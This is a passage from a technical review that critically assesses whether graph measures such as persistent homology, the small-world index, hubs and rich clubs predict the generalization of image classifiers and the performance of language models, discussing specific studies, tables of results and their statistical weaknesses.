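Finding the coefficients requires other networks whose gaps are already known. The method can therefore estimate the gap of an untested network, but only after someone has tested similar networks.

### Early estimates of test error

Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, used just two summaries of the loops. If loop $i$ appears at distance $b_i$ and disappears at $d_i$, the average life and midlife of $C$ loops are

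$$\lambda = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} (d_i - b_i), \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \frac{d_i + b_i}{2}$$

Each node in the graphs is a whole convolutional filter, represented by its average output. The experiments used six kinds of network trained to recognize objects, and smaller selections trained to recognize facial movements and to label every pixel of an image. The average correlation with the gap between training and test accuracy was −0.76 for life and 0.82 for midlife.

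With both summaries, the average error in the predicted test score was 8.5 percentage points for object recognition, 5.5 for facial movement recognition and 4.6 for pixel labelling. Corneanu and colleagues say this is as accurate as using a labelled test set, but that is true only if the test set is tiny. Even for a classifier with 50% accuracy, where sampling error is largest, testing on 25 random labelled images gives an average error of about 8 points, and testing on 100 gives about 4.

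They fitted a separate line for each kind of network across four object datasets, ranging from house numbers in ten classes to a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes. These datasets differ greatly in difficulty, so a line can fit well even if the summaries cannot distinguish between networks trained on the same dataset. They also trained on 30%, 50% or 100% of the data to produce a wider range of gaps. The amount of training data directly affects the gap, and they did not check how well it alone would predict the gap.

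A harder test leaves out an entire dataset when fitting the line. For the four kinds of network tested this way on object recognition, the average error rose from 7.2 to 10.5 points, and the worst case was 22.5. This test is closer to the situation in which the method would be most useful, because someone who already has a test set for the task could simply test the new network on it.

### A competition to predict generalization

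Ballester and colleagues took their networks from a competition at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) asked entrants to write a program that takes a trained network and its training data and returns a number that should increase with the gap between training and test accuracy. The competition had eight sets of networks, called tasks, numbered 1 to 9 with no Task 3. Entrants could download Tasks 1 and 2, and their results on Tasks 6 to 9, which stayed hidden, decided the winner.

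Task 1 contains 96 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of two depths, two widths, one or two fully connected layers, dropout on or off, an L2 penalty on or off, and three batch sizes (the number of examples per training step). Task 2 contains 54 networks trained on images of house numbers, with three depths, three levels of dropout, two levels of the L2 penalty, and three batch sizes. All the networks trained until they fit their training data almost perfectly, so the gap nearly equals the test error, and differences in training accuracy cannot explain why a measure predicts the gap well.

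Training settings can still make a poor measure look good. If deeper networks generalize better, a measure that only detects depth will rank them fairly well. The organizers therefore grouped networks that shared the same values of two settings. In Task 1, fixing depth and batch size gives six groups of 16 networks. Within each group, they checked how much a measure's ordering of two networks revealed about the ordering of their gaps:

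$$\text{score} = \min_{O}\ \frac{I(V_g;\, V_m \mid O)}{H(V_g \mid O)}$$

Here $V_g$ records which network of a pair has the larger gap, $V_m$ records which has the larger value of the measure, and $O$ is the choice of settings to hold fixed. $H$ is the uncertainty about $V_g$, and $I$ is the part of it that knowing $V_m$ removes. Taking the minimum over $O$ means a measure has to predict which network has the larger gap whichever two settings are fixed.

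Scores are usually reported multiplied by 100. Guessing scores 0, and a measure that orders 77% of pairs correctly in every group scores about 23. However, a measure that ordered every pair the wrong way round would score 100, because it would be as informative as one that ordered every pair correctly.

The winning team, Interpex, averaged 22.9 on the hidden tasks. It measured how cleanly a network's internal representations of different classes separate, and combined this with accuracy on blends of training images. The second-place team, Always Generalize, tested how well each network performed on altered training images. The third-place team, BrAIn, used properties of a graph built from the network's internal representations.

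### Persistent homology against its competitors

Ballester and colleagues used only Tasks 1 and 2 and did not calculate the competition's score. They compared their method with the three winning measures by fitting linear regressions on half the networks and predicting the gaps for the other half.

For comparison, Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, studied the same networks using margins, the distances from training examples to the boundary where the network's answer changes. Margins can be measured on the input image or on the activations of a hidden layer. Mouton summarized the distribution of margins at each of two or three hidden layers per network with five numbers, and used these numbers in a regression.

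In *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Local Measures of Distortion*, Rajagopal, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) looked at the smoothness of a network's representations. They trained a second classifier, a support vector machine, on the network's internal features and counted its support vectors, the training examples that determine its boundary. A more complicated boundary needs more support vectors.

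The table gives the R-squared of each approach. A negative value means that the predictions were worse than guessing the average.

| Predictor | Task 1 | Task 2 | Networks used for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent homology | 0.56 | 0.93 | Half |
| Always Generalize | 0.97 | 0.89 | Half |
| Interpex | −0.05 | 0.95 | Half |
| BrAIn | 0.45 | 0.72 | Half |
| Hidden-layer margins | 0.94 | 0.96 | Two thirds |
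| Number of support vectors | 0.59 | 0.81 | All |

Persistent homology came second on both tasks, behind a different team each time. On Task 2, its difference from Interpex was not statistically significant. Hidden-layer margins did better on both tasks, although Mouton had more networks for fitting. The support-vector result concerns test accuracy rather than the gap and was not tested on new networks, but it shows that a single simple count can come close to persistent homology on Task 1.

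The figures for persistent homology are also somewhat optimistic, because the table gives the best of 33 versions for each task. Ballester and colleagues tried 11 combinations of summaries, each computed on components, loops or both. The version that did best on Task 2 reached only 0.37 on Task 1.

Depth is a more serious concern. When Ballester and colleagues plotted the gap against the average death, the networks clustered clearly by number of convolutional layers. They acknowledge that depth strongly influences the gap, but do not report how well depth alone would predict it. The random split also meant that nearly every network in the test half differed from some networks in the other half in only one or two settings.

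There is some evidence that the graphs contain information about generalization beyond network depth. Among networks with the same number of convolutional layers, those whose loops died later on average, and with less spread, generalized better. However, Corneanu and colleagues had found that a later midlife went with a larger gap. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, since a loop's death equals its midlife plus half its life, and the studies used different nodes and datasets. But one cannot safely assume the direction of the relationship in a new kind of network.

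### The other six tasks

Mouton's results for hidden-layer margins show that success on Tasks 1 and 2 is a poor guide to success on other tasks. R-squared was 0.93 on Task 4 and 0.69 on Task 6, but only 0.24 on Task 9 and 0.22 on Task 8, and it was negative on Task 7 (−0.27) and Task 5 (−0.85). Tasks 4 and 5 have the same design and data, except that the networks in Task 5 lack batch normalization, so a regression that works well with this standard training technique can fail completely without it.

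Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, obtained better results by measuring margins on the input image in only a few directions. They used the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most, because reaching the nearest boundary in any direction often requires changes that never occur in real images. Their margins had an average rank correlation with test accuracy of 0.66 over all eight tasks, compared with 0.24 for ordinary input margins. On the hidden tasks, their method scored 27.0 on the competition's metric, compared with 22.9 for the winner and 23.6 for *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021), which tracks how accuracy changes as training images are increasingly distorted.

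Depth also caused problems for this measure. In Task 1, networks with two convolutional layers and networks with six followed separate lines, so the same margin corresponded to different test accuracies. The measure scored only 5.1 on Task 5. Still, Mouton and colleagues tested it on all eight tasks without tuning it on the hidden ones, so their evidence is much stronger than the evidence for persistent homology.

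*On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) predicts generalization without measuring the network's internal structure. It uses an image generator to create an artificial test set and measures the network's accuracy on it. This method beat all three winning teams by a large margin on tasks with CIFAR-10 images or networks like those in Task 1. It doesn't explain why a network generalizes, but it is a strong competitor for anyone who only wants a prediction.

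### Good averages can hide complete failures

Even the competition's score averages over many changes in settings. If one pair of networks in ten differs only in depth, a measure could get all of those pairs wrong and every other pair right. It would be 90% accurate overall but would always give the wrong answer to someone choosing between a shallow network and a deep one.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) proposed judging measures by their worst performance instead. They compared networks that differed in exactly one respect (learning rate, width, depth, dataset or amount of training data). They trained ten networks with different random seeds for each side of a comparison, giving 100 pairs, and discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalization was too small to distinguish from noise.

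The 24 measures tested included norms of the weights and estimates of how sensitive a network is to small changes in its weights, but not persistent homology. Every measure got the direction wrong every time in at least one comparison. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data. The effect of changing depth was much harder to predict, and many measures failed in most of those comparisons. Predictions about width were hard to assess because width barely affected generalization, so only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after removing noise.

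This standard is very strict, since a measure fails it by failing just one of thousands of comparisons. A measure could still be useful within a limited range, for example when depth never changes. Dziugaite and colleagues accept this and also report how measures perform in 90% of comparisons and for each setting separately. Researchers need to identify a measure's useful range before relying on it.

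Researchers could run part of this test on persistent homology without training new networks. Tasks 1 and 2 contain every combination of their settings, so researchers could pair networks that differ only in one setting, such as dropout, and check how often the method predicts their gaps in the right order. This could show whether the method works for every setting or mainly for depth. With only one network per combination, though, they could not separate real failures from random variation as carefully as Dziugaite and colleagues did.

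Studies also need to control for training time. *Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set* (Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2021) reports that the distance between a network's persistence diagrams at successive points in training correlates with its validation accuracy. But networks usually change less as training goes on, while accuracy rises and levels off. Distance and accuracy could therefore be correlated even if the diagrams contained no information about generalization beyond how far training had progressed.

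### Cost and data

Corneanu and colleagues took 5 minutes and 15 seconds on one processor to calculate the persistent homology of VGG-16, one of the larger networks they tested. Ballester and colleagues need 20 persistence diagrams per network. Mouton and colleagues' restricted margins take one to two minutes per network to calculate, but on a graphics processor, so the times are not directly comparable.

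Memory is also a limitation. Storing the activations of VGG-16's roughly 8,000 fully connected neurons for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take at least 3 gigabytes, not counting the convolutional layers. The calculation for loops is practical for only a few thousand neurons, which can be less than 1% of a modern network. Ballester and colleagues chose the sample of 2,000 images because it gave precise enough correlations, but they acknowledge that sampling neurons may lose information.

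Building the graph requires images but no labels, because the correlations depend only on activations. The choice of images may not matter much, since diagrams made from images of a single class mostly resembled those made from all classes, at least for the most and least accurate networks.

The regression is harder to obtain because it needs dozens of trained networks with known test accuracy. The networks in these studies were small image classifiers, but training dozens of versions of a large language model would cost far more than testing the model on new text. Studies of functional graphs in language models avoid this cost by comparing texts instead of models.

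## Do graph measures track how well language models perform?

Studies of language models use existing models. Some compare models of different sizes or checkpoints of a single model, and others compare how one model handles different texts. In the main study comparing models or checkpoints, a small-world index of attention heads rose as performance improved, but it also rose with training time and model size. Correlations between neurons are good predictors of which texts a model performs well on, but nobody has shown which graph property, if any, is responsible. Graphs of a model's reasoning steps have so far only weakly predicted the quality of that reasoning.

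### The small-world index of attention heads

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues reported that language models with a higher small-world index are better at abstract reasoning. They gave each model 400 puzzles from DRE-Bench, where each puzzle requires working out a hidden rule. Half came from an easier level, with rules about attributes, and half from a harder level, with spatial rules. They left out the two hardest levels because open models often fail them.

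Each head's averaged query vectors formed a table of 400 rows, one per puzzle. They reduced each table to the directions that account for 99% of its variation, then matched the directions of every two heads by canonical correlation analysis. If $\rho_q$ is the correlation between the $q$-th pair of matched directions, the similarity of heads $i$ and $j$ is

$$S_{ij} = \sum_q \operatorname{artanh}(\rho_q)$$

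Artanh turns a correlation of 0.5 into 0.55 and one of 0.9 into 1.47, so strong correlations count for more. The score is the sum of these values, so it also grows with the number of directions. A pair of heads with 100 matched directions at 0.5 scores 55, while a pair with 20 directions at 0.9 scores 29. The graph therefore partly reflects how many directions each head's queries vary in.

Huang and colleagues joined the 25% most similar pairs of heads and compared the graph's clustering and global efficiency with those of degree-preserving random graphs. At this density, efficiency can hardly raise the resulting index. Each joined pair contributes 1 to the average efficiency and every other pair contributes at most 1/2, so efficiency is at most 0.25 + 0.75/2 = 0.625. Random graphs already come close to that maximum unless their degrees are very uneven. An index well above 1 is therefore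 evidence that the heads form more triangles than chance would produce, not that the paths between them are unusually short.

Performance was measured by the loss on the correct answers, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token. A loss of 0.826 corresponds to a typical probability of 44% per token, and a loss of 0.375 to 69%. The first table shows results for Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, at seven checkpoints.

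| Training step | Loss, easier level | Index, easier level | Loss, harder level | Index, harder level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.509 | 0.676 | 0.826 | 0.459 |
| 11,000 | 0.468 | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.557 |
| 30,000 | 0.434 | 0.804 | 0.701 | 0.560 |
| 65,000 | 0.225 | 0.814 | 0.641 | 0.810 |
| 71,000 | 0.172 | 0.832 | 0.403 | 0.847 |
| 113,000 | 0.162 | 0.977 | 0.377 | 0.9996 |
| 143,000 | 0.137 | 1.008 | 0.375 | 1.186 |

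The index rises and the loss falls at every step on both levels. But almost anything that changes steadily during training would show the same pattern, and the two change most at different times. On the harder level, more than half of the total fall in loss happens between steps 65,000 and 71,000, but only 5% of the index's total rise happens then. Nearly half of the index's rise happens after step 71,000, when the loss barely changes.

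On that level, the index correlates at −0.92 with loss and 0.99 with the number of training steps. After accounting for training steps, the partial correlation between index and loss is about −0.3 on the harder level and +0.4 on the easier one. If the index tracked ability, it would be negative on both levels. Seven checkpoints are too few to distinguish either value from zero, so these data provide no evidence that the index adds information about performance beyond training time.

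On both levels, six of the seven checkpoints score below 1, which makes them less small-world than the random baseline. This is surprising because graphs built from similarities tend to have many triangles. Huang and colleagues report only the product of the two ratios, so it is unclear whether the early checkpoints lack triangles or have long paths. The fully trained model is barely small-world on the easier level.

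The second table compares six finished models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Loss, easier level | Index, easier level | Loss, harder level | Index, harder level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.082 | 1.816 | 0.241 | 1.702 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.095 | 1.585 | 0.281 | 1.600 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.098 | 1.375 | 0.299 | 1.594 |
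| Qwen3-4B | 0.114 | 1.218 | 0.340 | 1.272 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.138 | 1.193 | 0.341 | 1.210 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.169 | 0.919 | 0.580 | 0.934 |

Here the index follows the number of weights exactly. Only the two 8B models can be compared at equal size. The Qwen model has the lower loss and the higher index, as the hypothesis predicts, but on the harder level the two models' indices differ by less than 0.01. Llama and Qwen also divide text into tokens differently, so their losses per token are not quite comparable.

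Size alone cannot explain the differences in the index, though. The final Pythia checkpoint has more than twice as many weights as Llama-3.2-3B, but its index is slightly lower on both levels and its losses are similar or worse. This favours performance over size as the explanation, although Pythia also trained on far less text. The Pythia checkpoint at step 71,000 is evidence against performance as the explanation. On the harder level, its loss is much lower than that of Llama-3.2-1B (0.403 against 0.580), but its index is also lower (0.847 against 0.934).

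Huang and colleagues chose the 25% density after trying several, because it gave consistent comparisons across model families. They report the index only at that density, so readers cannot check whether the trend holds at 10% or 40%. They found the same trend with graphs built from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The standard deviations they give for the Pythia indices range from 0.12 to 0.88, which would be larger than most of the differences between the indices, but they may be in hundredths.

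A stronger test would compare models that differ only in their random starting weights or training data, with the same size and number of training steps. Scabini and Bruno were able to do this with thousands of small image classifiers. Even a few dozen small language models compared this way would be better evidence than six models that differ in almost everything.

### Core heads, bridge heads and pruning

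Huang and colleagues' own follow-up looks at individual heads. They divided the graph into communities with the Louvain method and gave each head two scores. If $s_{i,k}$ is the total edge weight between head $i$ and community $k$, and $s_i$ is the head's total edge weight, then

$$\text{core}_i = \frac{s_{i,\text{own}}}{s_i}, \qquad \text{bridge}_i = 1 - \sum_k \left(\frac{s_{i,k}}{s_i}\right)^2$$

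A head with 80% of its edge weight in its own community and 20% in one other has a core score of 0.8 and a bridge score of 0.32. A head with 40% in its own community and 30% in each of two others has scores of 0.4 and 0.66. The two scores are closely related, so a finding about one partly repeats a finding about the other.

Each attention head's importance was estimated from how strongly the loss responds to a tiny change in the size of the head's output. In Llama-3.2-3B, 89% of the heads in the top quarter by importance had low bridge scores, compared with 37% of the rest. High core scores were also more common in the top quarter, at 49% compared with 24%.

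The core figures are odd. Huang and colleagues count a core score as high if it is above the median, so about half of all heads should qualify, but these percentages imply that only 30% do. Either at least a fifth of the heads are tied at the median or the figures contain an error. The bridge figures add up correctly.

The important heads tend to connect within one community. This fits an index that mostly measures clustering, but it does not support the small-world idea's other claim, that links between communities help by keeping paths short.

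To test whether such heads matter, Huang and colleagues used the scores to decide where to prune. Each head's priority for pruning is

$$p_i = \tilde{B}_i\,(1 - \tilde{C}_i)$$

where $\tilde{B}_i$ and $\tilde{C}_i$ are the percentile ranks of its bridge and core scores. The average priority in a layer determines how many weights the whole layer loses, including those outside the attention heads. The individual priorities then determine how the losses fall on the heads within the layer. An existing pruning method, either SparseGPT or Wanda, picks the particular weights.

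They tested this on the six models in the second table, removing 50% or 70% of the weights. The new method gave lower perplexity on Wikipedia text, by up to 20%, than uniform pruning and two other ways of dividing the pruning among layers: FARMS, which uses the spectra of the weights, and ATP, which prunes later layers more than earlier ones. With 70% of Llama-3-8B's weights removed by Wanda, the new method raised average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks from 27.6% to 37.9%, compared with 35.9% for ATP.

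They then used the layer scores and head scores separately on Qwen3-8B. The table gives the resulting perplexities with 70% of the weights removed, next to those of the other methods.

| How the pruning is divided | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 30.1 | 71.1 |
| FARMS | 25.1 | 65.5 |
| ATP | 28.9 | 57.3 |
| Head scores only | 40.1 | 97.6 |
| Layer scores only | 30.3 | 58.3 |
| Layer and head scores | 20.1 | 52.6 |

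Huang and colleagues conclude that the layer scores provide the main signal and the head scores refine it. Their hypothesis concerns individual heads, but sparing the heads with the best scores worked much worse than pruning all heads equally. With Wanda, the layer scores account for about two-thirds of the improvement over uniform pruning, but ATP, which uses no graph, did slightly better. With SparseGPT, the layer scores alone gave no improvement, and only combining them with the head scores helped.

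The combination did work, including with graphs built from other sets of questions. But it is hard to explain why two signals that are useless or harmful alone work so well together. Shuffling the scores among the heads within each layer would show whether it matters which heads the method keeps.

Huang and colleagues' pruning method does not use the small-world index, but they measured the index afterwards and found that their method preserved it better than the others. When SparseGPT removed half of Qwen3-14B's weights, the index was 1.14 with their method and 0.80 with uniform pruning. However, any method that damages a model less will probably keep its activations, and everything calculated from them, closer to the originals.

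After pruning, the index also no longer corresponded to ability across models. After uniform pruning with SparseGPT at 50%, Llama-3.2-3B had the highest index of the six models, at 0.84, but averaged only 45.5% on the benchmarks. Qwen3-14B had an index of 0.80 and averaged 57.1%. So the model with the higher index is not always the more capable one.

### Heads that share information and heads that combine it

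Heads can also be connected by redundancy or synergy instead of similarity. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) built one graph of each kind for every model they studied. Two heads are redundant to the extent that each provides the same information on its own, and synergistic to the extent that they provide information only together. For example, you have to see two coins to know whether they show the same side. The researchers recorded the size of each head's output while a model wrote 100 tokens, then calculated redundancy and synergy for every pair of heads.

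Attention heads interacted mostly synergistically in the middle layers and mostly redundantly in the early and late layers. In Pythia-1B checkpoints, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. In every model tested, the synergy graph had higher global efficiency and the redundancy graph had higher modularity.

This result describes two graphs of the same model. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did not test whether models with a more efficient synergy graph perform better, so the result is not evidence that efficiency predicts ability. The gradual emergence in Pythia-1B has the same problem as the small-world index, because performance and training time increase together.

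Adding random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to redundant heads reduced accuracy the least. But the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, whereas the random ones come from the whole model. Comparing the synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would show whether synergy matters or only depth.

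The result also doesn't fit well with Huang and colleagues' account. They connect heads with similar activity, which is closer to redundancy than to synergy, and the heads they identify as important are similar mostly to heads within one community. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that heads with mostly redundant interactions matter least. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they used different activations and different measures of importance. Still, no single account of how heads should connect in a capable model yet fits both.

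### Predicting perplexity from correlated neurons

Zheng and colleagues asked whether the correlations between a model's neurons indicate how well the model predicts a particular text. They used passages of 256 to 1,024 tokens from a collection of web pages. They trained a simple predictor, called a probe, to estimate each passage's perplexity from the full correlation matrix, and a second probe to do so from the activations. The table gives the probes' R-squared on the 20% of passages held out from training.

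| Model | Activations, linear | Activations, small network | Correlations, linear | Correlations, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The middle layers gave the best predictions. With sparser graphs, the method also worked on models of up to 14 billion weights, where R-squared reached 0.91. The differences on new passages are large and consistent, so the correlations contain information about perplexity that the probes could not extract from the activations.

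However, the comparison is uneven because the correlation probe has far more inputs. GPT-2 has 768 neurons in each layer, so the activation probe has 768 inputs and the correlation probe has 589,824. Each correlation appears twice in the matrix, which leaves 294,528 different values. Even the 1% of edges that still gave an R-squared above 0.6 amount to about 2,900, and the probe also receives information about which edges were kept. The result shows that a small share of the graph is enough, but not that it works better than an equally large set of other statistics about the activations.

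The correlation matrix could also reflect simpler properties of the passage, such as its length. Shorter passages have noisier matrices, because two unrelated neurons typically show a chance correlation of around 0.06 over 256 tokens but 0.03 over 1,024. Longer passages also tend to have lower perplexity, because the model has more context for each prediction. Zheng and colleagues do not report how well length alone predicts perplexity.

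The probe's success may also depend partly on the subject of the text. In the same study, correlations predicted the release year of artworks and the location of places mentioned in a text better than activations did. For GPT-2, the best R-squared rose from 0.34 to 0.54 for years and from 0.57 to 0.65 for places. The correlations also helped to identify the academic subject of exam questions. If a probe can identify a passage's subject, it can learn which kinds of text are easier to predict. Testing it on passages of similar length and subject would show how well it works without those cues.

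Calling this a graph measure is also a problem because the probe depends completely on how the neurons are numbered, whereas clustering, modularity and path length stay the same under any numbering. The probe learns a separate coefficient for each pair of neurons, so it would fail on a copy of the model with its neurons in a different order, even though the graph would be the same. For the same reason, a single probe cannot be used to compare two models. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine small-worldness or modularity, and that whether such properties play any role is still an open question.

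They did find that a few neurons correlate strongly and consistently with the rest, and that disabling these hubs severely harms the model, as the next section discusses. The probe has no practical advantage for measuring perplexity, since anyone who has run the model on a passage to get the correlations can calculate the perplexity directly. It could be more useful for measuring properties that the model's output does not reveal, such as whether an answer is true (discussed later).

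### Graphs of reasoning steps

Researchers have also made graphs from the long solutions that reasoning models write before they answer. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) treated each line of a solution as one step and averaged the model's hidden states (its internal activations at a given layer) over the tokens in that line. They then grouped the steps from all the solutions into 200 clusters by these averages. Each cluster is a node, and an edge leads from each step's node to the next step's. In one example, one node contained multiplications and another contained lines beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsidered its work.

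The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained to reason on solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. On school mathematics problems, the reasoning version returned to an earlier node about five times per solution, far more often than the original. Its graphs also had larger diameters (the diameter is the length of the shortest route between the two nodes that are farthest apart). On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students, its graphs had a much higher small-world index.

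Among reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the 32B model was the most accurate on AIME and had the most cycles and the largest diameters. However, the share of solutions with at least one cycle was highest in the less accurate 14B model, at 100%. Minegishi and colleagues attribute some of the 14B model's cycles to a fault that made it switch back and forth between languages.

Solution length could explain much of this. Even if each step landed at random in one of 200 equally common clusters, a solution would have about a 50% chance of revisiting a node by its 18th step, and would almost certainly do so by its 50th. Longer solutions also visit more nodes, which tends to increase the diameter. Minegishi and colleagues do not compare solutions of equal length.

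The small-world index has the same weakness. A solution that never returns to a node forms a chain with no triangles, so its index is 0. The index also mixes units, because Minegishi and colleagues measure path length by the distance between hidden states but calculate the random baseline in steps. A model whose hidden states are further apart will therefore have a different index even if it visits the nodes in the same order. Diameter also depends on these distances, and hidden states generally grow in magnitude with depth, which may be why diameters were larger in deeper layers.

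Minegishi and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32B model on two versions of a set of 1,000 worked problems. Training on the improved version led to larger diameters and raised accuracy from 92.6% to 94.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems and from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME, or two more problems out of 30. They suggest using diameter to identify good training data. But comparing two datasets isn't enough to establish a relationship, and the model may just learn to write longer solutions from the improved one.

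*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) studied ten models and found that, among solutions to the same question, shorter ones were more often correct, as were those that spent less time reviewing earlier steps. The best predictor of correctness was the share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning, measured from a graph of the written solution. This measure depends on judging which branches failed, so it reflects the content of the reasoning as well as the shape of the graph.

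*The Shape of Reasoning* (Tan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly compared graph features with persistent homology. Eight models each solved 180 AIME problems. A separate language model converted each step of a solution into a list of numbers, so the graphs describe the written text, not the hidden states of the model that wrote it. The researchers scored the quality of each solution by matching its steps to those of an expert's solution and averaging the similarity of the matched pairs. A correct solution that takes a different route could therefore score poorly.

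Six graph features, including clustering, path length, diameter and the small-world index, accounted for an average of 6.4% of the variation in this score. Persistent homology accounted for 23.6%, but with 28 features. Adjusted R-squared, which corrects for the number of features, averaged 3.2% for the graph features and 11.2% for persistent homology. Persistent homology did better in seven of the eight models. Tan and colleagues did not test the predictions on new problems.

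The comparison also put the graph features at a disadvantage. Minegishi and colleagues clustered the steps of all solutions together, but Tan and colleagues clustered each solution's steps separately, into up to 200 clusters. A solution with 200 or fewer distinct steps therefore gets one node per step, and its graph is a chain without loops or triangles, regardless of the reasoning. The persistent homology features include the number of components, which indicates the number of steps, while the graph features do not directly include length.

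When Tan and colleagues combined all 1,440 solutions, the small-world index was not a significant predictor. Solutions with a loop matched the expert's steps slightly less well than those without one, the opposite of what you would expect if returning to earlier steps improved the reasoning.

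## Do trained networks have hubs and rich clubs, and does performance depend on them?

Trained networks have hubs, and language models fail badly when researchers disable them. No published study appears to have tested whether these hubs form a rich club by comparing a trained deep network with a null model. It is unclear whether the hubs matter because of their connections. Language models contain a few neurons with very large activations, which could look like hubs but be critical for reasons that have little to do with the graph.

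### Hubs often link to one another by chance

The rich-club coefficient is the density of the graph that remains after removing every node of degree $k$ or less:

$$\phi(k) = \frac{2E_{>k}}{N_{>k}\,(N_{>k}-1)}$$

Here $N_{>k}$ is the number of remaining nodes and $E_{>k}$ is the number of edges among them. In the two joined triangles, only C and D have a degree above 2. They share an edge, so $\phi(2)$ is 1, the highest possible value. The density of the whole graph is only 0.47, so C and D look like a rich club.

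However, hubs have many edges, so they have many chances to link to each other. In a sparse random graph with $m$ edges, the probability that two nodes share an edge is roughly the product of their degrees divided by $2m$. With 300 edges, this is 67% for two nodes of degree 20 and under 3% for two nodes of degree 4. Of the 54 graphs with the same degrees as the two triangles, 42 have an edge between C and D.

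Researchers therefore divide the coefficient by its average in degree-preserving random graphs. The number of hubs is the same in both, so the ratio simplifies to

$$\phi_{\text{norm}}(k) = \frac{\phi(k)}{\phi_{\text{rand}}(k)} = \frac{E_{>k}}{E_{>k}^{\text{rand}}}$$

For the two triangles, this ratio is 1 ÷ (42/54) = 1.29. A ratio above 1 is not evidence of a rich club here, because 78% of the random graphs score as high as the original.

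The ratio can also miss a club. If two of six nodes link to every other node, they must link to each other in any graph with those degrees, so the ratio is 1. Muscoloni and Cannistraci (2017), in *Rich-clubness test*, found this problem in a map of the internet. The largest hubs all linked to one another in both the real and the rewired versions, so the standard test found no rich club. They also tried a null model that tends to break links between hubs, and none of its 1,000 random graphs had as strong a club as the real map. But this test is easier to pass, because the null model has fewer links between hubs than chance would produce.

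Functional graphs are an extreme case because they are nearly complete, and the normalized rich-club coefficient of a complete graph is always 1 (*On the rich-club effect in dense and weighted networks*, 2008). The alternative to removing weak edges is to use a weighted coefficient, which measures the total weight of the edges between hubs instead of their number.

Weighted versions of the rich-club test can give conflicting results for a single network. In *A Unifying Framework for Measuring Weighted Rich Clubs*, Alstott, Panzarasa and colleagues (2014) applied three tests to the nerve tracts of the human brain. Hubs linked to one another more often than in rewired graphs, which indicates a rich club. But the edges between hubs were weaker than in graphs with the same edges but shuffled weights. When both edges and weights were randomized for the comparison, the brain network again showed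 a rich club. All three tests found a rich club in a network of airline routes.

A network can also have a rich club without many edges between its hubs. In *How Rich is the Rich-Club?*, Ramirez, Barjuan and Serrano (2026) compare the average number of edges a hub has to other hubs with the network's average degree. In the two triangles, each hub has one edge to the other, which is below the average degree of 2.33. Ramirez and colleagues deleted all edges among the best-connected 10% of nodes in real networks and calculated how fast an infection would have to spread to persist. This threshold rose by a median of 78% in rich-club networks where hubs averaged more edges to each other than the network's average degree, and by 16% in the other rich-club networks.

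### Rich clubs in brains and in a simulated cortex

Neuroscientists think hubs help the brain combine information from regions that otherwise work separately, and *Rich-Club Organization of the Human Connectome* (van den Heuvel and Sporns, 2011) describes their role in this as key.

In *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain*, Zamora-López, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested the idea on wiring maps of a roundworm, cats, macaques and humans. They used a simple mathematical model to estimate how strongly the activity of each pair of nodes would correlate. They call a network complex if these correlations are spread widely between 0 and 1, which excludes networks whose nodes are all independent or all do the same thing.

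Zamora-López and colleagues found that deleting every link between rich-club hubs lowered the complexity of simulated activity by 1.5% to 4.8%. In the worm and the macaque, none of 100,000 random deletions of the same number of other links lowered it as much. In the cat, 1.5% of the random deletions did, but in humans 22% did, so the human result could easily be due to chance. The study did not measure how well any animal or network performs a task.

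Rich clubs can also form in artificial networks that start with almost no connections. Tosi and Beggs (2017), in *Cortical Circuits from Scratch*, simulated 40 networks of 924 neurons that communicate through brief pulses, as brain cells do. The networks received pulse sequences representing sentences from a toy grammar. Connections grew or shrank according to local rules, such as one based on the relative timing of two neurons' pulses, and the simulation regularly removed weak connections and added new ones.

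Tosi and Beggs compared each network with 100 degree-preserving random versions. Excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, consistently formed rich clubs, whether the researchers defined hubs by incoming, outgoing or total connections. When they included inhibitory neurons, which have the opposite effect, a substantial minority of the networks had no rich club by outgoing or total connections.

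Unlike the other networks discussed so far, these did not learn by gradient descent, which reduces errors in small steps. They had no task, so the result does not show whether ordinary training produces rich clubs or whether rich clubs improve accuracy.

### Hubs without a measured rich club

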